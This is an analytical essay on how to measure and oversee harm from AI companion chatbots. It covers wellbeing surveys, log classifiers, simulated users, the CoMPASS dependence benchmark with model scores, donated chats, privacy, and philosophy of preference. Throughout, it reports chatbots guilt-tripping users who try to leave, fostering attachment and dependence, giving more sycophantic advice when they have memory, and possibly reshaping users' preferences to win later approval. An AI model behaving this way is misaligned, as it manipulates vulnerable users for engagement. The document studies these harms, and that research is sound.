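Validated wellbeing scales are fixed sets of questions about topics like life satisfaction, mood or loneliness. Researchers have tested them on many people, which makes results comparable across products. The scales can also detect harm that users do not connect with the product, if there is a comparison group.

The effects are usually small, so studies need many participants. Paying people to use less social media raised overall wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a simple trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

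people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.09 requires about 1,900 people in each group. Detecting one of 0.05, roughly the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram for five weeks in a later experiment, requires about 6,300. A large provider could easily find that many users, but academics usually have to pay participants. *Living with AI Companions* paid them $4 for the first survey and $10 for the follow-up, or about $9,100 in total. It also recruited only people who had used Character.AI for over a month, so it missed those who gave up sooner.

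A wellbeing score is too slow and too general to show which reply harmed a user. Developers could use it to choose between versions of a product, but it would be of little use for training one on individual replies. Even when the score is used only to choose between versions, a provider could raise its average by driving away unhappy users.

### How far to trust a later report

People may say they regret their screen time because they think they ought to. Asking them can also change their answers. Participants in *Before You Scroll Again* completed an average of 69 session surveys in a week, and one BITE user said the repeated questions had made them more suspicious of the chatbot's praise. The questions may have biased this user, or helped them make a better-informed judgement. Answers also depend on when people are asked. According to research that *Before You Scroll Again* cites, people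 tend to regret things they did in the short term, but in the long term they tend to regret things they failed to do. Someone might regret a late night with an AI companion the next morning, but years later regret only that they didn't call their friends.

These are good reasons not to treat the share of users who express regret as the share who are harmed. They matter less when a provider randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and asks both groups the same question, because general guilt about screens should affect both groups equally. People's willingness to pay for time limits also suggests that they sincerely want to cut down.

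A more serious problem is that the system can influence what users later report. A chatbot that convinces its user of a conspiracy theory may get a good rating six months later as well as on the day. A companion could also make people regret leaving instead of staying. De Freitas and colleagues measured guilt after a farewell partly by asking whether people regretted trying to leave. In that experiment, guilt did not explain why people stayed, but a companion that made its user feel guilty every night about leaving might eventually make them feel better about staying.

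Providers can reduce this risk by having someone else survey users outside the product, including people who have stopped using it. They could also pay a random group of heavy users to stop for a few weeks, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media, and then ask what they think of their earlier use. Keeping the answers about regret out of training would help, but managers who use them to choose which version to release are still optimising for those answers, though more slowly.

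Finally, choosing a wellbeing scale involves judging what makes a life good. Half of the wellbeing ratings in *Living with AI Companions* concern loneliness, belonging and support, so someone content with little social contact would score badly. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the gain in wellbeing came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, while happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. A scale without questions about concentration might have shown no benefit.

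Defenders of these measures can reply that using session length also involves a choice, since it treats more time as better. Measuring regret lets users judge their use by their own standards, and a provider could let them set their own goals, such as being asleep by midnight. Altman tried to do this in his principles for Sora. He offered fitness videos to people who wanted to get fit, and said that OpenAI would also help someone who truly wanted "to doom scroll and be angry", because it did not want to be paternalistic about what they considered time well spent.

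## Who outside can check what a private system shows its user?

A provider can survey users to learn whether they regret the time they spent, but an outsider who wants to know what the system showed those users needs other evidence. With shared media, viewers complain, critics write reviews, journalists investigate, and researchers audit the output by collecting samples or sending test inputs. All of this is harder when every user sees something different.

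Someone who complains about an AI companion can only send screenshots, which other users can't check against their own chats, whereas a regulator can watch the television episode a viewer complains about. Critics have a similar problem, because a reviewer who uses a companion for a month is judging a version that has adapted to them. Complaints still work when a company changes everybody's product at once. Do and colleagues describe the protests in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o, which some users regarded as a friend.

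Journalists and researchers depend on users who hand over their chats. Some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*, Etienne Brisson founded it after an uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Reporters had independently confirmed the events behind some of the logs. Journalists and researchers can use such chats to prove that individual cases happened, but not to measure how common they are.

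Audits are also less effective for these systems. Cha (2026) points out in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that auditors of search engines and recommenders could repeat a test and list the possible outputs. A generative system's possible outputs can't be listed this way, and its replies depend on the user's history. The user's view of the replies may also change. Cha imagines someone who at first likes getting food suggestions from their own culture but later sees them as stereotyping. Even when a law requires an audit, the auditor still needs a way to see what users see.

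Outsiders can still detect behaviour that a system shows to nearly everyone. For example, the audit of how companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye needed only a few messages per conversation.

### What a provider can find in its own logs

The provider can see the most, but it may not look. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had not studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before autumn 2024. OpenAI then worked with MIT on the trial by Fang and colleagues and on an analysis of its own logs, which Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

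Researchers wrote 25 automated classifiers to find emotional conversations without anybody reading them. Each one used a language model to check a conversation for a specific sign, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey" or another pet name. Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem issues, dependence and problematic use. More specific ones ran only if a related broad one gave a positive result. The researchers made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, and kept the labels but not the text.

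The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers classed anyone among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on a given day as a "power user", and compared this group with a random sample of voice users. They followed about 6,000 power users for three months, all of whom spoke mainly English.

Power users triggered the classifiers more often than the comparison group did, in some cases more than twice as often. But a small minority accounted for most of the emotional use. Most power users triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Among people with at least 14 days of use, the rates mostly stayed level or fell over time, though they rose for a small group.

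The researchers also surveyed 4,076 people. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. For about 400 respondents, they could compare survey answers with classifier results. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the labels reflect a real difference between users.

An outsider could hardly have found this minority, and an average across all users would have hidden it. But the study can't show whether some people's conversations became more emotional because of ChatGPT or because of events in their lives. Phang and colleagues thought users should have to opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, so they could not just vary the chatbot's behaviour on the live product. The survey covered only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, although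 voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

The classifiers also make mistakes, and Phang and colleagues checked each one against only a small set of examples. In a study by Moore and colleagues, a language model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts about other people, but two researchers read them and found that only 82 did. Because Phang and colleagues did not keep the text, nobody can check their labels this way. They published the classifiers' instructions, so other researchers can use them on chats from elsewhere, but only OpenAI can repeat the analysis on ChatGPT's logs.

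### Simulated users

An outsider with no access to logs can have a language model play the user. This is cheap and exposes nobody's private conversations.

The main weakness is that simulated users don't behave like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative, too alike in style and rarely frustrated, and they rated the AI more favourably than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were also more polite and asked more questions than real users, and were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Both studies covered practical tasks that an AI carries out for a user, so the gap could be larger or smaller in companion chat. Tests with simulated users also can't measure a chatbot's effects on a real person, such as lost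 sleep or neglected friends, because they only show how the chatbot behaves.

### The CoMPASS benchmark

In November 2026, Singh, Keavney and colleagues published *CoMPASS*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) unrelated to the YouTube extension Compass. It measures how far a chatbot encourages a user who treats it as a person, becomes attached to it and starts to depend on it. The researchers argue that tests of single replies miss this gradual process. They cite an earlier benchmark in which, for 9 of 14 humanlike behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening exchange.

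In CoMPASS, Claude Sonnet 4 plays one of four characters, such as Ray, a recently widowed retired engineer of 58 who begins with small talk. The character then gradually does one of the following:

- treats the chatbot as a person
- expresses affection for it
- hands over decisions to it and uses it in place of human company
- does all three at once
- does none of them, as a control

The researchers ran each combination of character and behaviour five times on eight models, which produced 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges. Two language models judged every reply, scoring it from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour). The table gives the main judge's average scores across all conversations, including the controls.

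| Model | Accepts being treated as a person | Encourages affection | Encourages dependence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
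| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok Fast (older version) | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the character did all three things at once, the overall score rose significantly above the control for every model except the two Claude models. The increases ranged from 0.24 for GPT-5 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash. Models from the same company tended to have similar scores regardless of size, which suggests that companies can reduce this behaviour through training.

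The size of these differences depends on the judge. The main judge, also Claude Sonnet 4, gave 52% of replies a score of zero, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9% a zero. The highest model score was 7.1 times the lowest with the main judge, but 2.4 times with GPT-5.2. In 7 of 24 key comparisons, the two judges disagreed about whether pressure from the user raised or lowered a model's score.

The two judges nevertheless ranked the models in almost the same order, which is reassuring because Anthropic makes both the main judge and the two models that did best. Singh and colleagues treat the ranking as their firm result. They had no human raters to settle which judge was right.

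CoMPASS deliberately uses extreme simulated users, who are instructed to have a deep need to escalate and to keep going when the chatbot pushes back. It therefore tests how models respond to sustained pressure, but doesn't measure how many real users receive such replies. It also can't detect whether a chatbot would start a romance itself, because the simulated user always makes the first move. Its conversations of 12 exchanges may also be too short. In one preliminary run of 36 exchanges, the older Grok model called the user "my beloved".

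### Donated chat logs

Researchers can avoid unrealistic users by asking real ones for their chats, but then they see only the chats of people who agree. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looked for emotional overreliance in conversations from Replika and Character.AI. Of the 303 adult users in the original survey, 167 agreed to donate. The analysis excluded 37 of them because they had sent only screenshots, which left 130 people, or 43% of those surveyed.

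Even a random sample of 130 people could miss a serious problem that affects few users:

chance of missing everyone affected = (1 − share of users affected)^(number of people sampled)

If a system harms 1% of its users, a random sample of 130 users has about a 27% chance (0.99^130) of including none of the harmed users. OpenAI's logs covered enough people to make missing them all very unlikely.

People who donate their chat logs differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, the 237 Character.AI users who donated chats were more likely than non-donors to be single, to have used chatbots for a long time and to disclose personal matters. People with higher wellbeing were less likely to donate, so the logs may make companions look worse than they are. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it relies on assumptions about why people declined.

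The bias may be smaller for general assistants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that people who donated their ChatGPT histories used ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't, with a median of roughly one conversation every four days. But 76.5% of eligible donors also used another AI service at least monthly, and the researchers did not collect those chats. The data could therefore miss personal conversations, such as a donor telling Character.AI about their marriage.

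Donors can also omit conversations. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) acknowledges this possibility, although it asked for complete histories. Embarrassing chats may be the most likely to be left out and the most relevant to harm.

### Trials with a purpose-built chatbot

Researchers who build their own chatbot can control what it does and get nearly complete records. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used both this approach and donated logs. Of the 553 donated transcripts, 145 were usable, but these did not record how users had set up their Character.AI personas. The study added 386 transcripts from 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks to a researcher-configured chatbot with memory.

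Such a trial can also test whether personal history changes a chatbot's behaviour. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use the team's own chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's chats. With the profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. An auditor who tested the first three models with a new account would therefore have underestimated how much overly agreeable advice they gave these students.

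Researchers can't learn what a commercial chatbot is doing by studying one they built themselves. Few have enough users to train a system on return visits, as companies can. Participants also know that someone is collecting their chats, and may save their most intimate conversations for another app. Jain and colleagues let participants delete anything they did not want to share. Participants removed only 14 queries, perhaps because they had avoided sensitive subjects from the start.

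### The conflict with privacy

Intimate chats are often the ones users most want to keep private, so the conversations that most need checking may be the hardest to obtain. Researchers try to limit the intrusion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* paraphrased its quotations and used models running on the researchers' own machines, so no outside AI company received the chats. *The Rise of AI Companions* let donors remove sensitive passages on their own computers before sending their chats.

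Removing names from chat logs gives users limited protection. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines what anonymised ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in four countries can still reveal. A neighbour could identify the author of a chat that mentions a divorce, a rare illness and a job at the only school in a village.

Cha adds that people with minority tastes and values give up more privacy, because they have to reveal more about themselves to correct defaults that suit the majority. More personalisation is therefore a poor substitute for oversight.

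Privacy and oversight conflict most when a model runs entirely on the user's own device. The provider then has no log to check, as with Meta's incognito mode. Outsiders can test a fresh copy of the model, but not the version that has adapted to one person over a year.

### Partial answers

Aggregate reporting reveals the least about individuals. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) uses data OpenAI released at that time to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, a figure no outside method could have produced.

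Readers have to trust OpenAI's own counting. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described its methods in detail or promised regular updates, and that OpenAI had warned later figures might not be comparable. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers through secure repositories, and to publish safety results whatever the outcome. That would make the figures easier to check, but it would also let more people see the records.

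Users can also keep the logs and decide who sees them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used ChatGPT histories that 300 people obtained through their right of access under European data protection law and then donated. A user could also show a history to a doctor or a friend. This approach respects privacy better than company disclosure and could work for a model on a phone, if it saved its chats. But it depends on the user suspecting that something is wrong, and a person who has come to believe a chatbot's delusional claims won't suspect it.

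Cha proposes letting users flag harmful moments as they happen and compare them with descriptions from other users. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system built for users to examine generative AI together and report problems to its developers. Sharing descriptions could help someone recognise a pattern without publishing a whole chat. This still relies on people noticing the harm, and Cha's proposal covers only harms that users can identify themselves.

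A chosen contact can help when the user is in no state to ask for help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and suggests checking in, but includes none of the conversation.

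The suicide-prevention specialist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her peer support groups had wanted a feature like this, which they could set up while thinking clearly. But NPR's reporter and editor and several other users had never been told about the feature, and it did not work in voice mode. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving numbers. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who felt they were a burden to others to name a contact.

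Trusted Contact covers only self-harm, so chatting until three every morning would not trigger it. The contact never sees the system's messages, so the feature provides help in a crisis but not full third-party oversight. It also requires the provider to monitor conversations, so it could not work this way in a chat that the provider can't read.

### The case for putting privacy first

The strongest reason not to monitor private chats is that people may confide in a chatbot only when nobody else is watching. If they thought a researcher or regulator might read the chat, they might say nothing. They would then lose the benefit of confiding, and the observer would learn little.

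Monitoring would also expose many people who are in no danger. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations shows a serious problem, and that a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations it would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 11 of every 12 alarms would be wrong. Having staff check each alarm, as OpenAI does, protects people from mistaken notifications, but it means that strangers look at thousands of harmless private conversations. A thief or an abusive partner could also use the stored records.

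Supporters of oversight can reply that most of these chats are not private, because the company holds them. Shutting out everyone else protects the company from scrutiny as well as the user from exposure. This is a good argument against letting the provider alone decide what to disclose, but it doesn't justify giving more people access to the chats. Someone who puts privacy first could consistently want to shut out the provider too.

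Outsiders can do much useful scrutiny without seeing anyone's chats. They could ask a company what its reward models predict and what its live tests found, and they could test its models with simulated users. These checks would have caught a system trained to prolong conversations whatever the consequences, but they would miss harm that develops only through one person's long history with a companion, unless that person chose to show somebody. A defender of privacy has to accept that some of this harm will go unseen, as it does when people write only in a diary.

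## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should count?

Even someone who could read every message in a companion app would need a standard for judging whether a conversation was good for the user. The user's own preferences are the obvious standard, but they can conflict. Suppose Nora chats with her AI companion until 2 a.m. on a work night. At noon she is exhausted and wishes she had gone to bed. A year later she says it was worth it, because nights like that got her through a lonely winter.

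The four main candidates for the preference that counts are the choice Nora made at the time, her desires about her own desires, what she would want if she were informed and calm, and her later judgement. The recent philosophical work on AI mostly concerns feeds of recommended content, so applying it to an AI companion takes some inference.

### The choice made at the time

If Nora's choice at 2 a.m. counts, then staying up was good for her, provided she understood what she would lose by it. This is close to Bernheim's position, and it means no one else has to judge her reasons. The usual defence of recommender systems, that they benefit people by satisfying their preferences, rests on a similar idea. Khosrowi and Beck dispute that defence in *Like It or Not* (2026).

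People's choices vary with circumstances that give them no reason to choose differently. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even though this had no bearing on how hungry they would be the following week. Similarly, Nora's bedtime might depend on whether the companion's last message ended with a question. If she stays up until two after one closing line but stops at midnight after another, we can't tell which night was better for her by deferring to her choice.

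### Wanting to want something

In a 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as Nora's desire to keep chatting, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. Nora has a second-order desire if she wishes she did not want to chat so much, or that her desire for sleep would win. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. Both take the drug, but the one who hates his craving and wants it to lose does so against his own will, while the other is happy to act on his.

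This standard depends on how Nora regards a wish, whatever the hour, so it does not automatically favour her preference at noon. At noon, she may wish she had gone to bed only because she wants to feel less tired. At 2 a.m., she may fully endorse her wish for company, or she may hate it while she types.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) uses Frankfurt's idea as one part of an account of authenticity; the other part is self-understanding. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire and would rather be a painter. On this account, repeating a habit does not make it more authentic, so if Nora rejects her wish to stay up, two hundred late nights do not make that wish more her own.

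### What Nora would want if informed and calm

Other philosophers ask what a person would want under better conditions. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant thinking through the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, free from pressure by other people. Nora would picture both the next day's meetings and the empty flat. Her wish to chat would count if it survived, however foolish it looked to anyone else, but not if it faded.

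In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagined an improved version of a person, with full information and no errors of reasoning, and asked what this improved self would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who craves milk. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, because milk would make him feel worse. The two selves can have different needs, so a perfectly informed Nora might have no use for a companion herself but still want the real, lonely Nora to have one that winter.

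Economists have a similar test. As Infante and colleagues explain, Thaler and Sunstein, who made "nudges" famous, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that such tests depend on values from outside the person's preferences, because someone has to decide what counts as full information. Nora might need to know only how tired she will be, or also what the winter would have been like with friends she never made. The verdict could depend on which facts are included, and a provider would have to guess at most of them.

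### The judgement of a later self

A later self knows more about what happened. At noon Nora knows how tired she is, and a year later she knows how the winter turned out. But looking back can distort her judgement. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that after making a choice, people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. So Nora may think the night was worth it partly because she chose to spend it that way.

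Nora's values may also have changed. Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. One sign of an improvement is that the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, as it would if Nora had once judged her life only by her work and later saw that she had ignored her need for company. She may have drifted if she has merely stopped minding being tired. Someone would need to know her reasons, as well as her rating of the night, to tell which had happened.

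Kanwal and Tran turn the later self's judgement into a formal rule for AI systems. They write τ for the whole course of events and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end, time T. A function D measures how dissatisfied the person is when looking back. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative, and low if they are content with what happened. The system's behaviour is acceptable only if

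D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate.

The result depends on T, the time of evaluation. Suppose dissatisfaction, D, runs from 0 to 10 and the limit is 3. If Nora's D is 7 at noon and 1 a year later, the same night breaks the rule if T is noon but not if T is a year later. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and mention that a designer could instead require the person's endorsement over a period of time.

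### If the companion shaped the final preferences

The rule has a more serious problem if the system has influenced the preferences used to judge it. Suppose the companion spent the year telling Nora that human friends let people down and that nobody else understood her. She might end the year just as satisfied with her late nights as if it had helped her, and D would be 1 in both cases. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in their final-reward objective. Kanwal and Tran's rule limits dissatisfaction rather than setting a target, so a system gains nothing by reducing it further once it is below the limit. But when dissatisfaction is above the limit, the system can still comply by changing the user's preferences.

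Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints. One is that the system must not be expected to increase errors in the factual beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. This would prohibit the system from convincing Nora that her friends had dropped her when they hadn't, but not from being so agreeable that other people came to seem tiresome to her.

Another constraint limits the system's influence on preferences:

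influence at time t = distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under a baseline

The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an educational product, a human tutor. The designer caps both the influence at each step and the total over all steps. Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how much Nora prefers the companion to human company. Without the companion it would stay at 0.2, but with it the score rises by 0.05 a month. After a year the score is 0.8, which is 0.6 above the baseline, and the twelve monthly gaps add up to 3.9. If the cap on each month's gap were 0.5, the companion would exceed it in the eleventh month, even if Nora were delighted with the change. Kanwal and Tran describe this cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap.

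The influence constraint can therefore detect a slow shift that the user has come to approve of. But it measures only how far the user has moved from a baseline, so it would count equally against a companion that had helped a shy person enjoy parties. The baseline is also hard to establish, because nobody can observe how Nora would have spent the winter without the app.

Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's preferences already reflect something like addiction. They also say their constraints are only one possible set, and they leave the choice of measures, limits and baseline to later work. A provider that made those choices itself could probably set them so that most products met the constraints.

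### Why a system would have to ask

Every standard except the choice made at the time requires information that ordinary use does not provide. Brown makes this argument about social media feeds. Someone might scroll past one video and then stop for twelve seconds on another. They may have enjoyed it and want more, or it may just have caught their eye. They may think such videos are a waste of time and wish the feed would show them something else. They may be watching because they hate it, or their spouse may have started talking to them. The feed receives the same signal in every case.

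Brown concludes that feeds trained on behaviour frustrate second-order desires by design, and that a better system would almost certainly have to ask people what they want. It might use surveys, let users choose among feeds run by other organisations, or discuss recommendations with them. People neglect the buttons that feeds already have, but Brown points out that this does not show how they would respond to these options.

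Brown's argument is strong for passive signals such as watch time, but weaker for deliberate acts. Setting a time limit, deleting an app or switching off notifications is also behaviour, and can reveal that somebody wants to resist a desire. In a companion app, Nora can also type that she wishes she could stop, although her provider would still have to decide to use that information.

Schuster and Lazar (2024) similarly argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that people may click on headlines about what a former celebrity looks like now while having a higher-order preference not to be so easily tempted. Even a feed that shows the right things may serve a motive that the user rejects. In one of their examples, someone gives a depressed friend the attention she deserves by reading all her posts, but does so because the drama is gripping, and dislikes this about themselves.

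As a remedy, Schuster and Lazar propose an assistant, built on a language model, that would choose online content for its user. It would ask about the user's higher-order and lower-order preferences, discuss particular recommendations, and explain its choices. The user could also tell it to nudge them when they gave in to their lower-order preferences too often. Schuster and Lazar suggest funding the assistant by subscription to reduce the incentive to maximise engagement. They admit that users may not be willing to spend time training it, and that a hijacked assistant could be even more manipulative than an ordinary recommender.

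A subscription would not remove the problem for a companion app, since its maker also needs customers to renew. If the companion itself asked Nora about her late nights, her wish not to disappoint it might affect her answer.

### A test of reflective dialogue

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested whether a conversation can help people work out what they want and convey it to a system, with the aim of producing a reward model for each person. In the first study, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples in a simple grid world was behaving respectfully towards the other characters. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk when it could not avoid harm. Neither study involved media or companionship.

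The procedure had four steps:

1. The system showed the participant a varied set of examples and asked for a judgement and an explanation of each.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others. The person said whether these mattered, and could revise their earlier answers.
3. The system asked about the example that it was least sure how to classify.
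4. The language model used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements of new cases.

The dialogue took about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. Participants then labelled 50 scenarios, some of which the researchers used to check the predictions. The comparison system selected examples in the same way but left out the reflective dialogue.

| Study | With reflection | Without reflection | Conventional model trained on 30 of the person's labels |
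|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Driving dilemmas | 65% | 53% | 79% |

The figures for the first study give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection improved the predictions in both studies, but the second had only nine people, so the gain there could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. The reflective system needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. But when the conventional model had 30 labels to learn from, it predicted people's judgements of the driving dilemmas much better.

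In interviews, several participants in the first study also said that the system's suggestions during the dialogue had led them to reconsider what they meant by respect. Since they labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, the system may have predicted their labels better partly because they had adopted its ideas. Edelman and colleagues likewise warn that in long conversations with AI, it becomes hard to tell what users would have said for themselves from what they merely accepted from the model. If a companion asked Nora whether last night had been a mistake or something she needed, its wording could influence which answer seemed right to her.

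### Is there a rational self to consult?

Infante and colleagues doubt that better questions would always uncover a true preference. They argue that economists, in their version of the informed-preference test, picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, correcting the shell's faults, such as inattention and weak will, should reveal the agent's real preferences. Infante and colleagues think psychology gives no reason to expect this.

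They illustrate the point with Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still be unable to say which is more valuable overall. If so, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, and Joe has no hidden preference to discover. A fully informed Nora might likewise understand both the comfort and the exhaustion without being able to say which matters more.

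They concede that the picture of a far-sighted self struggling against a short-sighted one is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They mainly object to extending it to everyday inconsistencies. By that standard, a month of broken resolutions to stop at midnight would be much better evidence against Nora's late nights than one miserable lunchtime.

What a person prefers on reflection can also come from guilt or convention. At noon Nora may be repeating what her colleagues think about people who talk to chatbots. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, notes that people with close relationships to AI companions often face shame and stigma. If Nora would not regret staying up just as late with a friend, her regret may come more from embarrassment than from lost sleep.

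The impulsive wish may even be the more authentic one. Leuenberger argues that a companion can let people safely explore parts of themselves that they suppress in front of others. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Her behaviour may have reflected something she had missed when she thought about who she was. A feed that showed her only what she asked for might never have raised the question. Similarly, Nora may stay up late because she needs company more than she likes to admit at noon.

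People can also misread their own behaviour. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she has been behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her family, but the feed is responding to her neighbourhood. Nora could likewise mistake the effect of a clingy goodbye message for a deep need of her own. Her companion is unlikely to correct her because, as Leuenberger points out, it tends to agree with users and has only the information they give it.

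Those who favour reflection can reply that they don't need a hidden rational self. *The Econ within or the Econ above* appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, to defend correcting preferences. If Nora wants to keep her friends, knows that late nights leave her too tired to see them, and has no wish to stop staying up late, she can notice the conflict herself. But she could also resolve it by caring less about her friends, so coherence alone doesn't determine what she should give up.

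They can also use Frankfurt's approach to reply to the point about guilt. Nora can ask whether she endorses her embarrassment, just as she can ask whether she endorses her wish to chat. She may decide that she would rather not care what her colleagues think.

Infante and colleagues would accept economists using corrected preferences as a simplified model of a person's inconsistent choices, as long as the economists don't claim to have found what the person really wants. A provider could likewise use next-day ratings as a working rule and admit that another rule might be equally defensible.

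### Limits that users set in advance

Nora can manage her conflicting preferences by setting a limit in advance, without anyone having to decide which one is her true preference. At eight in the evening, she could tell the app to close at midnight and make the limit hard to override. People who trust choices as a guide to preferences have a reason to respect the limit, because she chose it. The limit can also express a second-order desire in a form that a system can record.

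Brown notes that 78% of participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set binding time limits and kept using them into the final weeks. This suggests that most people still approved of the limits after living with them, since someone acting on passing guilt would have been more likely to drop them. Users may feel differently, though, about locking themselves out of a conversation with an AI companion.

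A critic could ask why Nora's preference at eight in the evening should override her preference at two in the morning. At eight she may be less tired, but she is also less lonely, and she cannot foresee every night. If her father died that evening, a midnight limit would cut her off just when she most wanted to talk. An override with a ten-minute wait would let her continue if she still wanted to, but it would also make it easier on an ordinary night to give in to the impulse she set the limit to resist.

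A defender can reply that the earlier self does not have to be wiser. People routinely make plans and promises that restrict what they can do later, and a limit that Nora can change the next day still leaves her in control. She could also review it every few months, and raise or remove it if she comes to think her late nights are worth the lost sleep.

The company could still influence her decision. A companion could persuade her at 11:55 to extend the limit, and a system trained on session length might learn to do that. To prevent this, the company could keep the setting outside the chat, delay any increase until the next day, and exclude such increases from the training reward. These measures would not help someone who stays up until two every night and never wants a limit.

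## When may others interfere with an adult's private use?

Nora chose her own midnight limit. If a government or a company imposed one on her so that she would sleep, that would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Philosophers have mostly argued about paternalism with drink, drugs and seat belts in mind. Their views lead to different conclusions about four measures for companion apps:

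- a notice that the user is talking to an AI
- a default time limit that the user can switch off
- a ban on manipulative replies when users say goodbye
- a ban on romantic companions for adults

### Mill's argument and Arneson's defence of it

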